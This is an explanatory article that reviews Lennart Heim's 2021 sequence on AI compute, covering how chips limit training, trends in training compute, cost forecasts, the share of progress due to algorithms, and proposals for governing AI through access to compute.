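# Lennart Heim's "Transformative AI and Compute": computing power as a driver of AI progress and a lever for governing it

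## What is the sequence, and what does it mean by compute?

*Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) is a sequence of four blog posts and a summary by Lennart Heim, an electrical engineer, about the computing power that goes into AI systems, which people in the field call "compute". Heim measures how fast developers were increasing the compute they used for training, asks how much anyone will be able to afford in future, and argues that governments could influence AI by controlling access to it. "Transformative AI" is the foundation Open Philanthropy's term for AI that brings a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution.

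Heim wrote the sequence as a summer fellow of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university programme on threats to humanity's survival. His mentors were Ashwin Acharya of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, and Michael Andregg of the hardware company Fathom Radiant. Heim posted the summary on 23 September 2021 and the third part on 14 October. The posts appeared on the EA Forum and LessWrong, where people discuss risks from AI.

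Heim says he spent roughly 300 hours on the sequence, partly to test whether the subject suited him, which is why it ranges so widely. He labels it "Exploratory to My Best Guess" and says he is surer of his views on hardware than of what hardware trends mean for AI progress and its timing. The label fits, because he is an engineer explaining his own field when he describes how computers work, but he mostly collects and sorts other people's arguments about what drives AI progress.

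In the first post, *What is Compute?*, Heim explains how a computer works and what AI systems use it for. He then updates a well-known chart of training compute, finding a doubling time of 6.2 months since 2012, and gathers the arguments that more compute makes AI more capable. In *Forecasting Compute*, he examines the compute part of a forecast of transformative AI by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. He also suggests ways to improve such forecasts, including getting researchers to publish how much compute they used.

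*Compute Governance and Conclusions* is much shorter. In it, Heim sketches why compute might be easier to govern than talent, ideas or data, and complains about how little research and data there was to build on. The fourth post, *Compute Research Questions and Metrics*, is an appendix that Heim calls "more of a draft". It contains a long list of open questions, a list of hardware start-ups, and a guide to the units engineers use to measure computers.

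The reception was friendly and fairly quiet. One LessWrong reader was slightly disappointed that the first post seemed more of a recap than anything new. Heim agreed and said the newest part was probably the updated trend. On the EA Forum, one commenter thought the second post deserved more upvotes than it got.

### A computer in three parts

Heim divides a computer into logic, memory and interconnect. Logic carries out operations, such as adding two numbers or checking which is larger. Memory stores the numbers and the results, and the interconnect moves data between logic and memory.

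The parts limit one another. Suppose a job needs 100 seconds of arithmetic and 150 seconds of moving data, and the chip can do both at once. The job takes 150 seconds. Doubling the speed of the logic cuts the arithmetic to 50 seconds, but the job still takes 150 because the logic sits idle while the data moves. Only a faster interconnect would shorten the job, and only until the arithmetic took longer than moving the data.

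Modern chips are usually limited by how fast they can fetch data. In the appendix, Heim gives bandwidths for Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of the time: about 2 terabytes a second from the chip's own memory (he wrote gigabytes, and a commenter pointed out the error), up to 600 gigabytes a second to neighbouring A100s over Nvidia's special link, and 64 gigabytes a second over a standard connection. Nvidia rates the A100 at about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second for the 16-bit numbers common in AI. To keep the logic busy, a program has to perform about 155 operations on every byte it fetches from the chip's memory and nearly 5,000 on every byte that arrives over the standard connection, which few programs do all the time.

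Heim calls the unused capacity a "processing overhang". If someone found a way to move data much faster, existing logic designs would do more useful work. Anyone who forecasts hardware progress from logic speed alone would miss that jump.

### Counting operations

"Compute" can mean a quantity or a speed. The usual unit of quantity is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Heim compares the quantity to the distance of a trip, which is fixed even though the time it takes depends on the vehicle. The sequence uses "FLOPs" for the quantity, which confused at least one newcomer. According to a note in the LessWrong post *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead*, Heim has since come to favor FLOP and FLOP/s.

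The speed on a chip's data sheet is a peak that real work seldom reaches. A program's utilisation is the share of that peak it reaches. Heim gives three reasons for the shortfall. First, data arrives too slowly. Second, work doesn't divide perfectly among chips, so ten chips rated at 10 trillion FLOP/s each deliver less than 100 trillion FLOP/s together. Third, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip doesn't always arrange them in the best way.

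Heim puts the training of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, at about 3.64 × 10^23 FLOP. A chip with the A100's peak of 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s does about 10^14 useful operations a second at a utilisation of one third, which is Cotra's assumption in the forecast that Heim discusses. At that rate, training takes 3.5 billion chip-seconds, or roughly a million chip-hours, so a thousand chips would finish in about 40 days. At full peak speed, they would finish in under 14 days.

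Heim's figure for GPT-3, 3.64 × 10^23 FLOP, seems to take its digits from the wrong column of OpenAI's table. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) lists 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, and in the next column gives the same quantity as 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day). With the right number, the example comes to about 840,000 chip-hours, or 35 days. The 16% error makes no difference to a trend that spans many powers of ten.

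One third is a reasonable guess for utilisation, though it varies a lot. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) measured the speed of two translation models during training. The larger one, Transformer (Big), ran at 6.7 trillion FLOP/s on an Nvidia P100 with a peak of 19 trillion, a utilisation of 35%. On Google's TPU v2 it reached 28.8 of 46 trillion, or 63%. The second model, Evolved Transformer, needed 1.6 times fewer operations for the same accuracy, but it saved less than a tenth of the training time on the P100 (3.2 days against 3.5) because its utilisation there was only 25%. An operation count is therefore a poor guide to training time or cost unless the utilisation is also known.

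Compute figures can also mislead in smaller ways. Chips handle 16-bit numbers faster than 32-bit ones, so a chip's speed means little unless the number format is given. Some people count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, and others count it as two. Heim doesn't think this matters much for trends when training compute is doubling about every six months.

### Training, inference and the final run

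An AI developer spends compute in two ways. Training sets the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer. OpenAI's calculation for GPT-3 makes the difference easy to see. Passing one token (a word or a piece of one) through the network takes about two operations per parameter. In training, the computer must also work backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter, and that brings the total to six. GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters and its training took in 300 billion tokens:

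6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP

Inference needs only the two forward operations, so one token takes about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP, roughly a trillionth of the compute used in training. Heim attributes the gap to training usually taking thousands of backward passes for a single input. That may be true of systems that train repeatedly on a small dataset. But GPT-3 was trained on most of its text no more than a few times, and its training took so much compute because there was so much text.

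Inference still adds up to a lot of compute. GPT-3 would use as much compute for inference as for training after processing 900 billion tokens, which would take nine days for a service with a hundred million users, each using a thousand tokens a day. Heim notes in a footnote that inference probably takes most of the world's AI compute. Patterson and colleagues cite an Nvidia estimate that inference makes up 80–90% of the machine-learning workload, and a similar figure from Amazon's cloud business.

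Heim bases his analysis on the compute used in the final training run, which produces the finished model. Developers usually train dozens to hundreds of other models first to try out designs and settings, but he excludes these from "compute used". He argues that the final run's compute is the better proxy for what a system can do, while the earlier runs matter for what it cost to develop. That seems right for comparing systems, but it means his figures understate, perhaps badly, how much compute a laboratory needs to produce one.

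### Why Heim calls compute a driver of progress

Heim states his central claim more strongly in the abstract than in the body of the first post. In the abstract, he writes that more computational resources have "mainly" driven modern progress in AI. In the post, he calls the relative importance of compute, data and algorithms unclear, and says only that experts seem to agree compute has mattered at least as much as the other two. His evidence supports this weaker claim better than the one in the abstract.

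Heim starts with "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton describes a pattern in which researchers build human knowledge into their systems, which helps for a while, until a more general method that exploits more computation overtakes them. He thinks two methods, search and learning, can scale this way without limit. The essay is one expert's reading of the field's history, with no measurements and no count of cases that went the other way. It supports a claim about which algorithms win, and not quite a claim for compute over algorithms, since search and learning are algorithms that somebody had to invent.

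The scaling hypothesis goes further. Its strong form, as the writer Gwern Branwen stated it in 2020, predicts that once researchers have a network design that scales, they need only train larger and larger versions to get more sophisticated behaviour. Heim cites the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as evidence and says the hypothesis became more plausible to him as he worked. One step between two models is weak evidence that more compute alone produces such gains. Heim also leaves open whether the right design already existed in 2021.

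Oddly, Heim only briefly mentions the experiments on scaling laws, which were probably the best evidence then available. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had found in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting text falls along a regular curve as compute grows over several powers of ten. Their measurements concern prediction error, though, and don't show how much a given drop in error adds to a system's abilities.

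For progress in algorithms, Heim relies on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Hernandez and Brown trained later designs until they matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the boom in neural networks, on a standard image-recognition test. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a halving every 16 months. Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for progress in chips, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period. The figure of 44 depends partly on how long AlexNet was trained. It would have been 30 if AlexNet's makers had stopped when further training was barely improving its accuracy.

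Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency up to 2018 by a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs. This gave a 7.5-million-fold rise in "effective compute", meaning compute adjusted for better methods. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about a fifth of that rise and raw compute for the rest. But they believe 25 is too low, because their method doesn't measure the advances that first make a capability possible. They suggest these might add another factor of 100 or more, and a factor of 100 would raise the algorithms' share to nearly two fifths. They had few data points on few tasks, and were unsure whether hardware or algorithms had contributed more.

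The last piece of evidence is a survey of machine-learning researchers. For AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Katja Grace, John Salvatier and their collaborators told respondents that hardware had become 20 times cheaper in ten years, and asked how much less progress they would have expected if it had become only 5 times cheaper. The median answer was 50% less, the same as for halving progress in algorithms. It was 40% less for halving either funding or the effort put into training data, and 30% less for halving the number of researchers.

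The survey result is a tie between compute and algorithms, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 64 people answered the question on hardware and 59 the one on algorithms. The wording of the question also noted that a 5-fold fall is about half of a 20-fold fall on a logarithmic scale, so anyone who assumed that half the input gives half the progress would answer 50%. The survey is good evidence that researchers in 2016 thought hardware mattered, but not of how much it mattered.

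Heim also uses "compute milestones", which are estimates of the computation in a human brain, in a lifetime of learning or in the whole evolution of the brain. He reasons that if AI systems pass these milestones and still lack general intelligence, the missing piece must be algorithmic. The comparison helps with forecasting, but it is hardly independent evidence, since it assumes that computation is the right thing to compare.

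When a commenter questioned Heim's view that public research groups must spend far more on compute to keep up, he replied that he would change his mind if he saw more evidence that algorithms were the stronger driver of AI progress.

Part of Heim's case for studying compute doesn't depend on how much it drives AI progress. Operations can be counted, but nobody has a good unit for the quality of data or of an idea. In his simplified picture, compute also varies only in quantity. Better data or a better algorithm might make a system safer, but he sees no way for compute to do that, so the only thing left to decide is who gets how much.

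## How fast was training compute growing, and how long could that last?

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published "AI and Compute", an analysis of 15 well-known AI systems. They found that the compute behind the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since AlexNet in 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Three years later, Heim still called it the best analysis available, although its newest system, the game-playing program AlphaZero, dated from the end of 2017.

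For the first post of *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim joined a data-collection project run by Jaime Sevilla and others, and fitted trends to 57 systems published between 1957 and 2021. Training compute doubled every 18 months before 2012 and every 6.2 months from 2012 to mid-2021. Most papers didn't report their training compute, so many of the data points are estimates based on a model's size or how long it had trained on known chips.

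The gap between doubling times of 3.4 and 6.2 months compounds. Compute that doubles every 6.2 months grows about 3.8-fold a year and 800-fold in five years, while compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 11.5-fold a year and 200,000-fold in five years. Someone who expected a capability to need 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would have put it about five years away on Heim's trend and less than three years away on OpenAI's.

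Heim's data gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for the period OpenAI studied, from AlexNet to AlphaZero, so the two datasets agree for those years. Growth slowed after 2017. Only three later systems in Heim's data (AlphaStar, Meena and GPT-3) used more compute than AlphaGo Zero, the largest system in OpenAI's chart. Alex Lyzhov calculated that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which came out about two and a half years earlier. If OpenAI's trend had continued, GPT-3 would have used more than 400 times as much.

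A reader on the EA Forum suspected that the choice of systems mattered too. OpenAI had picked systems that "used a lot of compute for their time", which tends to produce a steeper trend, while Heim's group took any system that was important, highly cited or record-breaking. Heim replied that the criteria were nearly equivalent once he excluded systems designed to be efficient, such as those meant for phones. His 6.2-month doubling time excluded these systems. Including them raised it to about 7 months, though there were only one or two. Excluding them also fits poorly with his own remark in the post that ignoring efficient models "cannot be the answer".

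### One trend or two

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) used the next version of the dataset, which had 123 systems, in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. They found that training compute doubled about every 21 months up to 2010 and every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022 (95% interval 5.0 to 6.2 months). They expect most of their individual estimates to be right within a factor of two.

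They also proposed an explanation for OpenAI's figure. From late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, a few companies trained systems with roughly 100 times as much compute as others from the same time. Training compute for these large-scale systems then doubled about every 10 months, while for all other systems it kept doubling in just under six. A single trend line drawn through both groups in 2018 would have made a sudden jump in budgets look like very fast steady growth.

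This account is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large-scale systems by eye and set a statistical cut-off afterwards. Moving the cut-off made little difference (the group's doubling time went from 10.3 to 11.6 months), but the group has only about 20 members. By their own figures, training compute doubled every 3 months across the seven large-scale systems up to December 2017 and every 8.7 months across the 15 later ones. Growth in compute for the largest runs therefore slowed, however one divides the data. The possible causes they list are the chip shortage of 2020–22, the difficulty of spreading one model over many chips, limited budgets, and companies keeping their largest models to themselves.

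The slowdown didn't last, at least for language models. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. That is a bit faster than Heim's 6.2 months and close to the 4.8 months that Sevilla and colleagues found for language systems alone. The recent trend is less certain, since Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that data on closed models is limited after early 2025.

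### What a training run could cost

How long growth can last depends on who will pay for it. In the second post of *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim takes his framework from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which asks when somebody will be able to afford a training run large enough to produce transformative AI. Cotra multiplies three things:

effective compute in a year = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent × algorithmic progress

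Effective compute rises 12-fold if chips deliver twice as many operations per dollar, the budget triples, and better methods halve the compute needed. In the model, each of these factors grows at a steady rate and then levels off, following an S-shaped curve.

Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off after a million-fold gain by 2100. She based her spending estimate on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which cost about 0.5% of US GDP for four years. She reasoned that AI would be worth more, so spending on a single training run could reach a maximum of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She expected algorithmic progress to halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, until the total reduction reached a limit between 10-fold and 100,000-fold.

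Cotra estimated the hardware gain over the next 20 years or so by multiplying five factors. More efficient transistors give a factor of 3. Designing chips for deep learning, with less precise numbers and faster links between parts, gives a factor of 6. If progress slows, chipmakers can spread their research costs over more years of sales, which gives a factor of 2, and buyers can use each chip for longer before it is obsolete, which gives another factor of 2. Larger production volumes, more specialisation and closer optimisation give the last factor of 2.

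3 × 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 144

A 144-fold gain in 20 years is a doubling every 2.8 years, slightly slower than the rate in Cotra's model. She called these estimates "unusually unstable" and thought a hardware expert could easily change her mind. Heim liked the idea behind them, that hardware will get cheaper if it stops getting better.

If compute keeps growing at Heim's rate, spending in this model reaches its limit of 1% of US GDP in about 11.5 years. Compute grows 3.8-fold a year, and the amount of compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, or grows 1.32-fold a year, so spending has to grow 2.9-fold a year. It starts at $1 million, Heim's figure for the most expensive published run, AlphaStar, and has to grow 210,000-fold to reach about $210 billion, which was 1% of US GDP in 2020. On OpenAI's trend, this would take less than six years. Ryan Carey made a similar calculation from OpenAI's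 figures in 2018 and expected the trend to end within 3.5 to 10 years.

The starting price is doubtful. Sevilla and colleagues cite estimates of $12 million for AlphaStar and $35 million for AlphaGo Zero. But the starting price affects when the growth ends far less than the growth rate does, and starting from $12 million brings the end forward by only a little over two years.

### Bigger budgets or better chips

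In this example, most of the growth comes from higher spending, but Heim thought people overestimated spending's contribution. Others had attributed any growth beyond Moore's law to bigger budgets. He called this a mistake, because Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, not changes in chip design. The biggest such change was the move, around the time of AlexNet, from general-purpose processors to graphics chips (GPUs), which perform many calculations in parallel. He thought more specialised chips might bring further gains of this kind, as they had in Bitcoin mining, if AI workloads became uniform enough.

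Heim acknowledged that he had no figures to settle the matter. The best breakdown he could cite was by Hernandez and Brown, who attributed a factor of 37,500 in the 300,000-fold growth reported by OpenAI to spending and to running more chips in parallel. That leaves a factor of 8 for hardware, about what Moore's law would give in six years, so their breakdown can't be used to rebut an objection to relying on Moore's law.

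Epoch AI's later measurements mostly go against Heim's argument. They show the cost of training frontier models rising 3.5-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, which is very close to the measured rate. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that growth comes from higher spending. Heim's argument may still hold for the years around 2012, when researchers moved to GPUs, but they could make that move only once.

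Heim was right that AI chips could improve faster than Cotra assumed. They improved 1.49-fold a year, which means doubling every 1.7 years rather than the 2.5 she assumed. There was almost no gain until mid-2024, then roughly a doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A longer-run estimate from Epoch AI is 1.35-fold a year, or a doubling every 2.3 years, which is close to her guess.

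### Running out of time, chips and money

Developers have also obtained more compute by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. This can't go on for long, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods and overtake one who started earlier.

The best length for a training run depends on how fast chips and algorithms improve. Suppose chips improve 1.35-fold a year and algorithms 3-fold, or 4.05-fold together. For a fixed finishing date, a run of L years has L years to compute, but its technology is L years old by the time it finishes. Its effective compute is therefore proportional to L × 4.05^(−L), which is highest when L = 1/ln 4.05, or 0.71 years (8.6 months). Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach this length around 2027, with a 90% range from 2025 to 2029. If runs then stop getting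 longer, 5-fold annual growth in training compute falls to about 3.6-fold, unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

More chips may be hard to get. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, only half as fast as frontier training compute. So far the leading companies have kept up by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year, it will reach about 80% within five years.

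From then on they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. Epoch AI estimates that quadrupling their compute every year would require the world's capital spending on AI to more than double annually, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be feasible only if AI was already speeding up economic growth dramatically. Spending in 2026 is approaching 3% of US GDP, three times Cotra's cap, though her cap applied to one training run and this figure covers all the world's AI chips and data centres. Money doesn't seem to be the tightest constraint yet. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) examined Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop frontier compute from growing.

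### How much of the progress was compute?

The growth in training compute matters less if compute isn't what makes AI better. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of the compute used had typically been too high.

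A model trained with 10^26 operations used about 320 times as much compute as GPT-3, which came out six years earlier. That is a doubling about every nine months. Had compute grown 5-fold a year from GPT-3, a 2026 model would have used about 5 × 10^27 operations, 50 times as much. Either growth in frontier compute has slowed since data on closed models became scarce, or Anthropic is getting frontier results with compute well below the trend.

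Kaplan's figure covers one company and is qualified by "most", which, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out on LessWrong, leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for the company's Opus 4 models, and lowered the guess after the announcement. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training, so it seems the figure can't be explained away as leaving out that stage.

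There is also an estimate that doesn't depend on a company's word. The difficulty with measuring progress over many years is that any one test is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by fitting 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, to a single formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps scores between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have scores on several benchmarks, the fit puts all the models on one scale, even those with no benchmark in common. On this scale the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

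Researchers can use such a scale to estimate how much less compute later models need to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues put the gain at about 6-fold a year, higher than the 3-fold (with a range of 2 to 6) that Epoch AI used for its limit on training length. Both are far above the estimates Heim had in 2021. Hernandez and Brown's halving every 16 months is a 1.7-fold gain a year, and Cotra's assumption comes to between 1.3-fold and 1.4-fold. Over five years, Cotra's rate gives at most a 6-fold gain, while 3-fold a year gives 243-fold. If the later estimates are roughly right, the worst error in the affordability model was in algorithmic progress, the one factor Heim had declared out of scope.

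With compute growing 5-fold a year and algorithms improving 6-fold, algorithms account for slightly more than half of the growth in effective compute. If compute doubles only every nine months, as the comparison of Claude with GPT-3 suggests, their share is about two thirds. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) gives a similar guess of 60% or 80% of overall progress. These shares are rough, partly because Ho and colleagues reduce everything a model can do to one number. But they are hard to reconcile with the claim in Heim's abstract that compute was "mainly" driving progress.

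Changes in the pace of progress support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index built with this method has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. Training compute growth has not accelerated comparably. Around the same time, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and put more emphasis on reinforcement learning. However, reasoning models use more compute for each answer, which a count of training operations does not include.

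The effects of algorithms and compute are also hard to separate. Many improvements help only in large training runs, as Davidson (2026) explains with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*: a new network design might save a tenth of the compute at 10^20 operations but make training four times as efficient at 10^25. Someone who compares only large runs will credit the whole gain to the algorithm, though it would have helped little without the compute. Researchers also need compute to test ideas for better algorithms. Kaplan, who emphasizes algorithms, still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

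### Compute outside the final run

Heim's metric leaves out those tests. Some of the costs Anthropic had to publish when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 show how much the metric can miss. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers.

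By a rough calculation, a final run of 10^26 operations would cost about a twentieth of the $4.5 billion or more that Anthropic spent on research compute in those six months. Nvidia's H100, the chip that followed the A100, has a peak of about 10^15 operations a second for 16-bit numbers. At a utilisation of one third, the run would take about 83 million chip-hours, which comes to $250 million at an assumed $3 an hour. Several such runs, or a much larger one, would still leave a lot of money for experiments, abandoned models and other work.

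The total is also growing quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Inference is growing too, and by more than a count of operations suggests. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

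## Why did Heim think compute could be governed, and what did he propose?

Governing AI through compute makes sense only if powerful AI needs a lot of compute and governments can control compute more easily than the other things AI needs. Heim spends most of *Transformative AI and Compute* on the need for compute. He covers governance in a section of only about 500 words in the third post, where he names no compute threshold, agency or method of enforcement.

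Heim borrowed much of his reasoning, and he credits *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021), a list of possible projects from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group in Oxford. The list already included projects on cloud companies as a point of control and on China's access to advanced chips. In a passage that appears in Effective Thesis' student guide *Governance of artificial intelligence*, Anderljung argues that powerful AI will probably soon need massive amounts of compute, "especially if the scaling hypothesis proves correct". Controlling compute would achieve less if it turns out to matter less for AI progress.

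### Why compute is easier to control

Heim lists three features that might make compute easier to govern than talent, ideas or data. First, computers take up physical space, and supercomputer centres are commonly the size of football fields, so they are easier to track than software. Second, they need a lot of energy, and water for cooling. Third, only a few companies can make advanced chips. Heim adds that a few cloud providers, such as Amazon and Google, own much of the hardware, and that Google rents out its own AI chips but does not sell them.

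He gave a fuller version of the argument two years later on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). Anyone can copy an algorithm or dataset in seconds, and the owner still has the original. But a chip can be in only one place, and nobody else can use it while one person is using all its capacity. Heim calls this "excludability".

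The other advantage is that compute can be counted. A developer with 1,000 A100s, each with a peak speed of 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s, can do at most about 8 × 10^23 operations in 30 days. A training run of 10^25 operations would take more than a year. A regulator who knows how many chips a developer has therefore knows the largest model it could have trained, without seeing any of its code. Data can't be measured this way, because a gigabyte of Wikipedia and a gigabyte of forum posts differ greatly in value.

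Heim calls these two properties "fundamental features" of compute, but the narrow supply chain only a "state of affairs". In 2023, Nvidia designed the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced chips of all kinds, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the machines needed to produce them. This concentration gives a few governments a lot of influence, but it could change. The dominance of a few cloud providers could also change, though the 2021 post lists it under physical space, as though it followed from the size of the buildings.

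Heim's other argument, in the first post of *Transformative AI and Compute*, starts from the view that compute varies only in quantity. He expects more compute to make systems more capable and potentially less safe. Governments could therefore use compute to limit who builds a powerful system, but not to make the system itself safe.

He calls this a best guess and a strong simplification. It leaves out that a developer can spend compute on testing a model or looking for its flaws, as well as on making it more capable. In an appendix, Heim asks whether hardware has a role in safety beyond "just enabling more compute". But the argument does explain why he later called compute "somewhat of a blunt tool", since taking chips away from a developer stops its safety research along with everything else.

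### What the sequence proposes

Heim scatters his proposals over all four posts, and they differ a good deal in kind.

| Proposal | Kind |
|---|---|
| Restrict access to compute for "less cautious actors" | Policy goal, without a concrete policy |
| Get researchers to publish the compute, hardware and rough cost of their training runs | Request to researchers; possible rule for conferences |
| Write software that records compute during training | Request for a technical tool |
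| Collect data on compute, hardware performance and algorithmic efficiency, and separate the effect of higher spending from that of better chips | Research request |
| Move public research money towards computing infrastructure | Forecast and policy recommendation |
| Train more AI hardware experts, and more engineers for safety-minded organisations | Career advice |
| Find out whether anyone could shut off hardware remotely or build in a way for it to destroy itself | Open research question |
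| Harsher export controls on AI hardware, which the law might class as a weapon "within the next decades" | Forecast, in a footnote |

Heim's governance section centres on restricting incautious actors' access to compute, but he gives little support for this goal. He says there seems to be "more of a consensus" on it than on what to do about other parts of AI governance, though not on the policies for reaching it, and he bases this on his initial research and conversations with unnamed people in the field. He also doesn't say who would decide which actors are cautious. The post's summary calls the incautious ones "non-safety-aligned actors", which is no clearer. Without a test for caution, a government could call any rival incautious.

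Heim worked out the disclosure proposal in much more detail. In the second post of *Transformative AI and Compute*, he asks researchers to report the number of operations, the number format, the type and number of chips, the network connecting them, the software and the approximate cost. Ideally, they would also report utilisation and include the experiments before the final run. He thinks most researchers don't realise how useful this would be, and that those who do would have trouble finding the figures. He wants software that shows compute as readily as it shows a model's error during training.

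Heim admits that estimates within a factor of ten may be good enough for long-term trends. He still wants exact figures, partly because researchers had been using several estimation methods and partly because nobody could tell how much of the growth came from spending.

Heim modeled his proposed publication rule on the societal impact statement that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had required in 2020. But according to Anderljung and Carlier, the conference was already replacing that requirement in 2021 with a checklist on which authors could answer that their paper didn't discuss negative impacts.

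A conference rule also doesn't bind companies that don't submit their work. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. The proposal would probably have worked best for academic research, where the training runs are smallest.

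Heim predicts that AI groups will become more like groups in high-energy physics, which spend much of their money on equipment. He thinks this "will and should" happen within the decade, and that publicly funded groups won't be able to compete otherwise. A reader on the EA Forum asked how certain he was, since governments also fund physics and biology and might well pay for AI research on the same scale. Heim held to his view and mentioned two steps in that direction, a national AI research cloud that the US government was considering and Compute Canada. The reader then realised that they had misread Heim and in fact agreed with him. Neither asked whether public groups need to train the largest models or could do useful research on smaller ones.

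### Stolen models

Restricting compute mainly restricts training, and Heim concedes in the first post that someone who steals a trained model needs far less compute to run it. For example, training GPT-3 in 35 days would take about a thousand A100s. Its 174.6 billion parameters take up about 350 gigabytes as 16-bit numbers and fit in the memory of five 80-gigabyte A100s, few enough that no plausible restriction on access would stop a thief from getting them.

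If a developer publishes a model's parameters, people can get the model without stealing it. Meta published Llama 2's parameters in July 2023, and Pilz and colleagues note that such a release is irreversible. Compute still limits how many copies of a model anyone can run at once, so controls on compute could keep a thief from offering a stolen model to millions of people. These controls offer little protection when a single copy is enough to do serious harm.

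Heim's sequence doesn't cover how to prevent the theft of trained models. If compute controls depend on keeping them secure, the proposal should address information security as much as chips.

### Cheaper training

Training also gets cheaper every year as algorithms and chips improve, so a limit that keeps a capability out of most people's reach today will not do so for long. Pilz, Heim and Brown address this with a simple model:

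performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. As both improve over time, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it (the "access effect"). A given investment also buys better performance each year, so those who spend the most stay ahead (the "performance effect").

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability costs $100 million today, and that chips improve 1.35-fold and algorithms 3-fold each year. The cost then falls about fourfold a year. After five years it is roughly $90,000, which a small research group could afford, and $100 million buys about 1,100 times as much effective compute as it did at the start. Pilz and colleagues report a similar decline in image recognition, where the cost of training a classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell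 from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or nearly fourfold a year.

They reply that the biggest spenders will usually discover dangerous capabilities first. Governments can make these companies test their models and share what they find, and then use the time before others catch up to prepare defences. The companies could also use their stronger models for defence, for example by finding security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The leaders' advantage may be larger in practice than the model implies, because they keep raising their budgets and no longer publish their best methods. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million, and training GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

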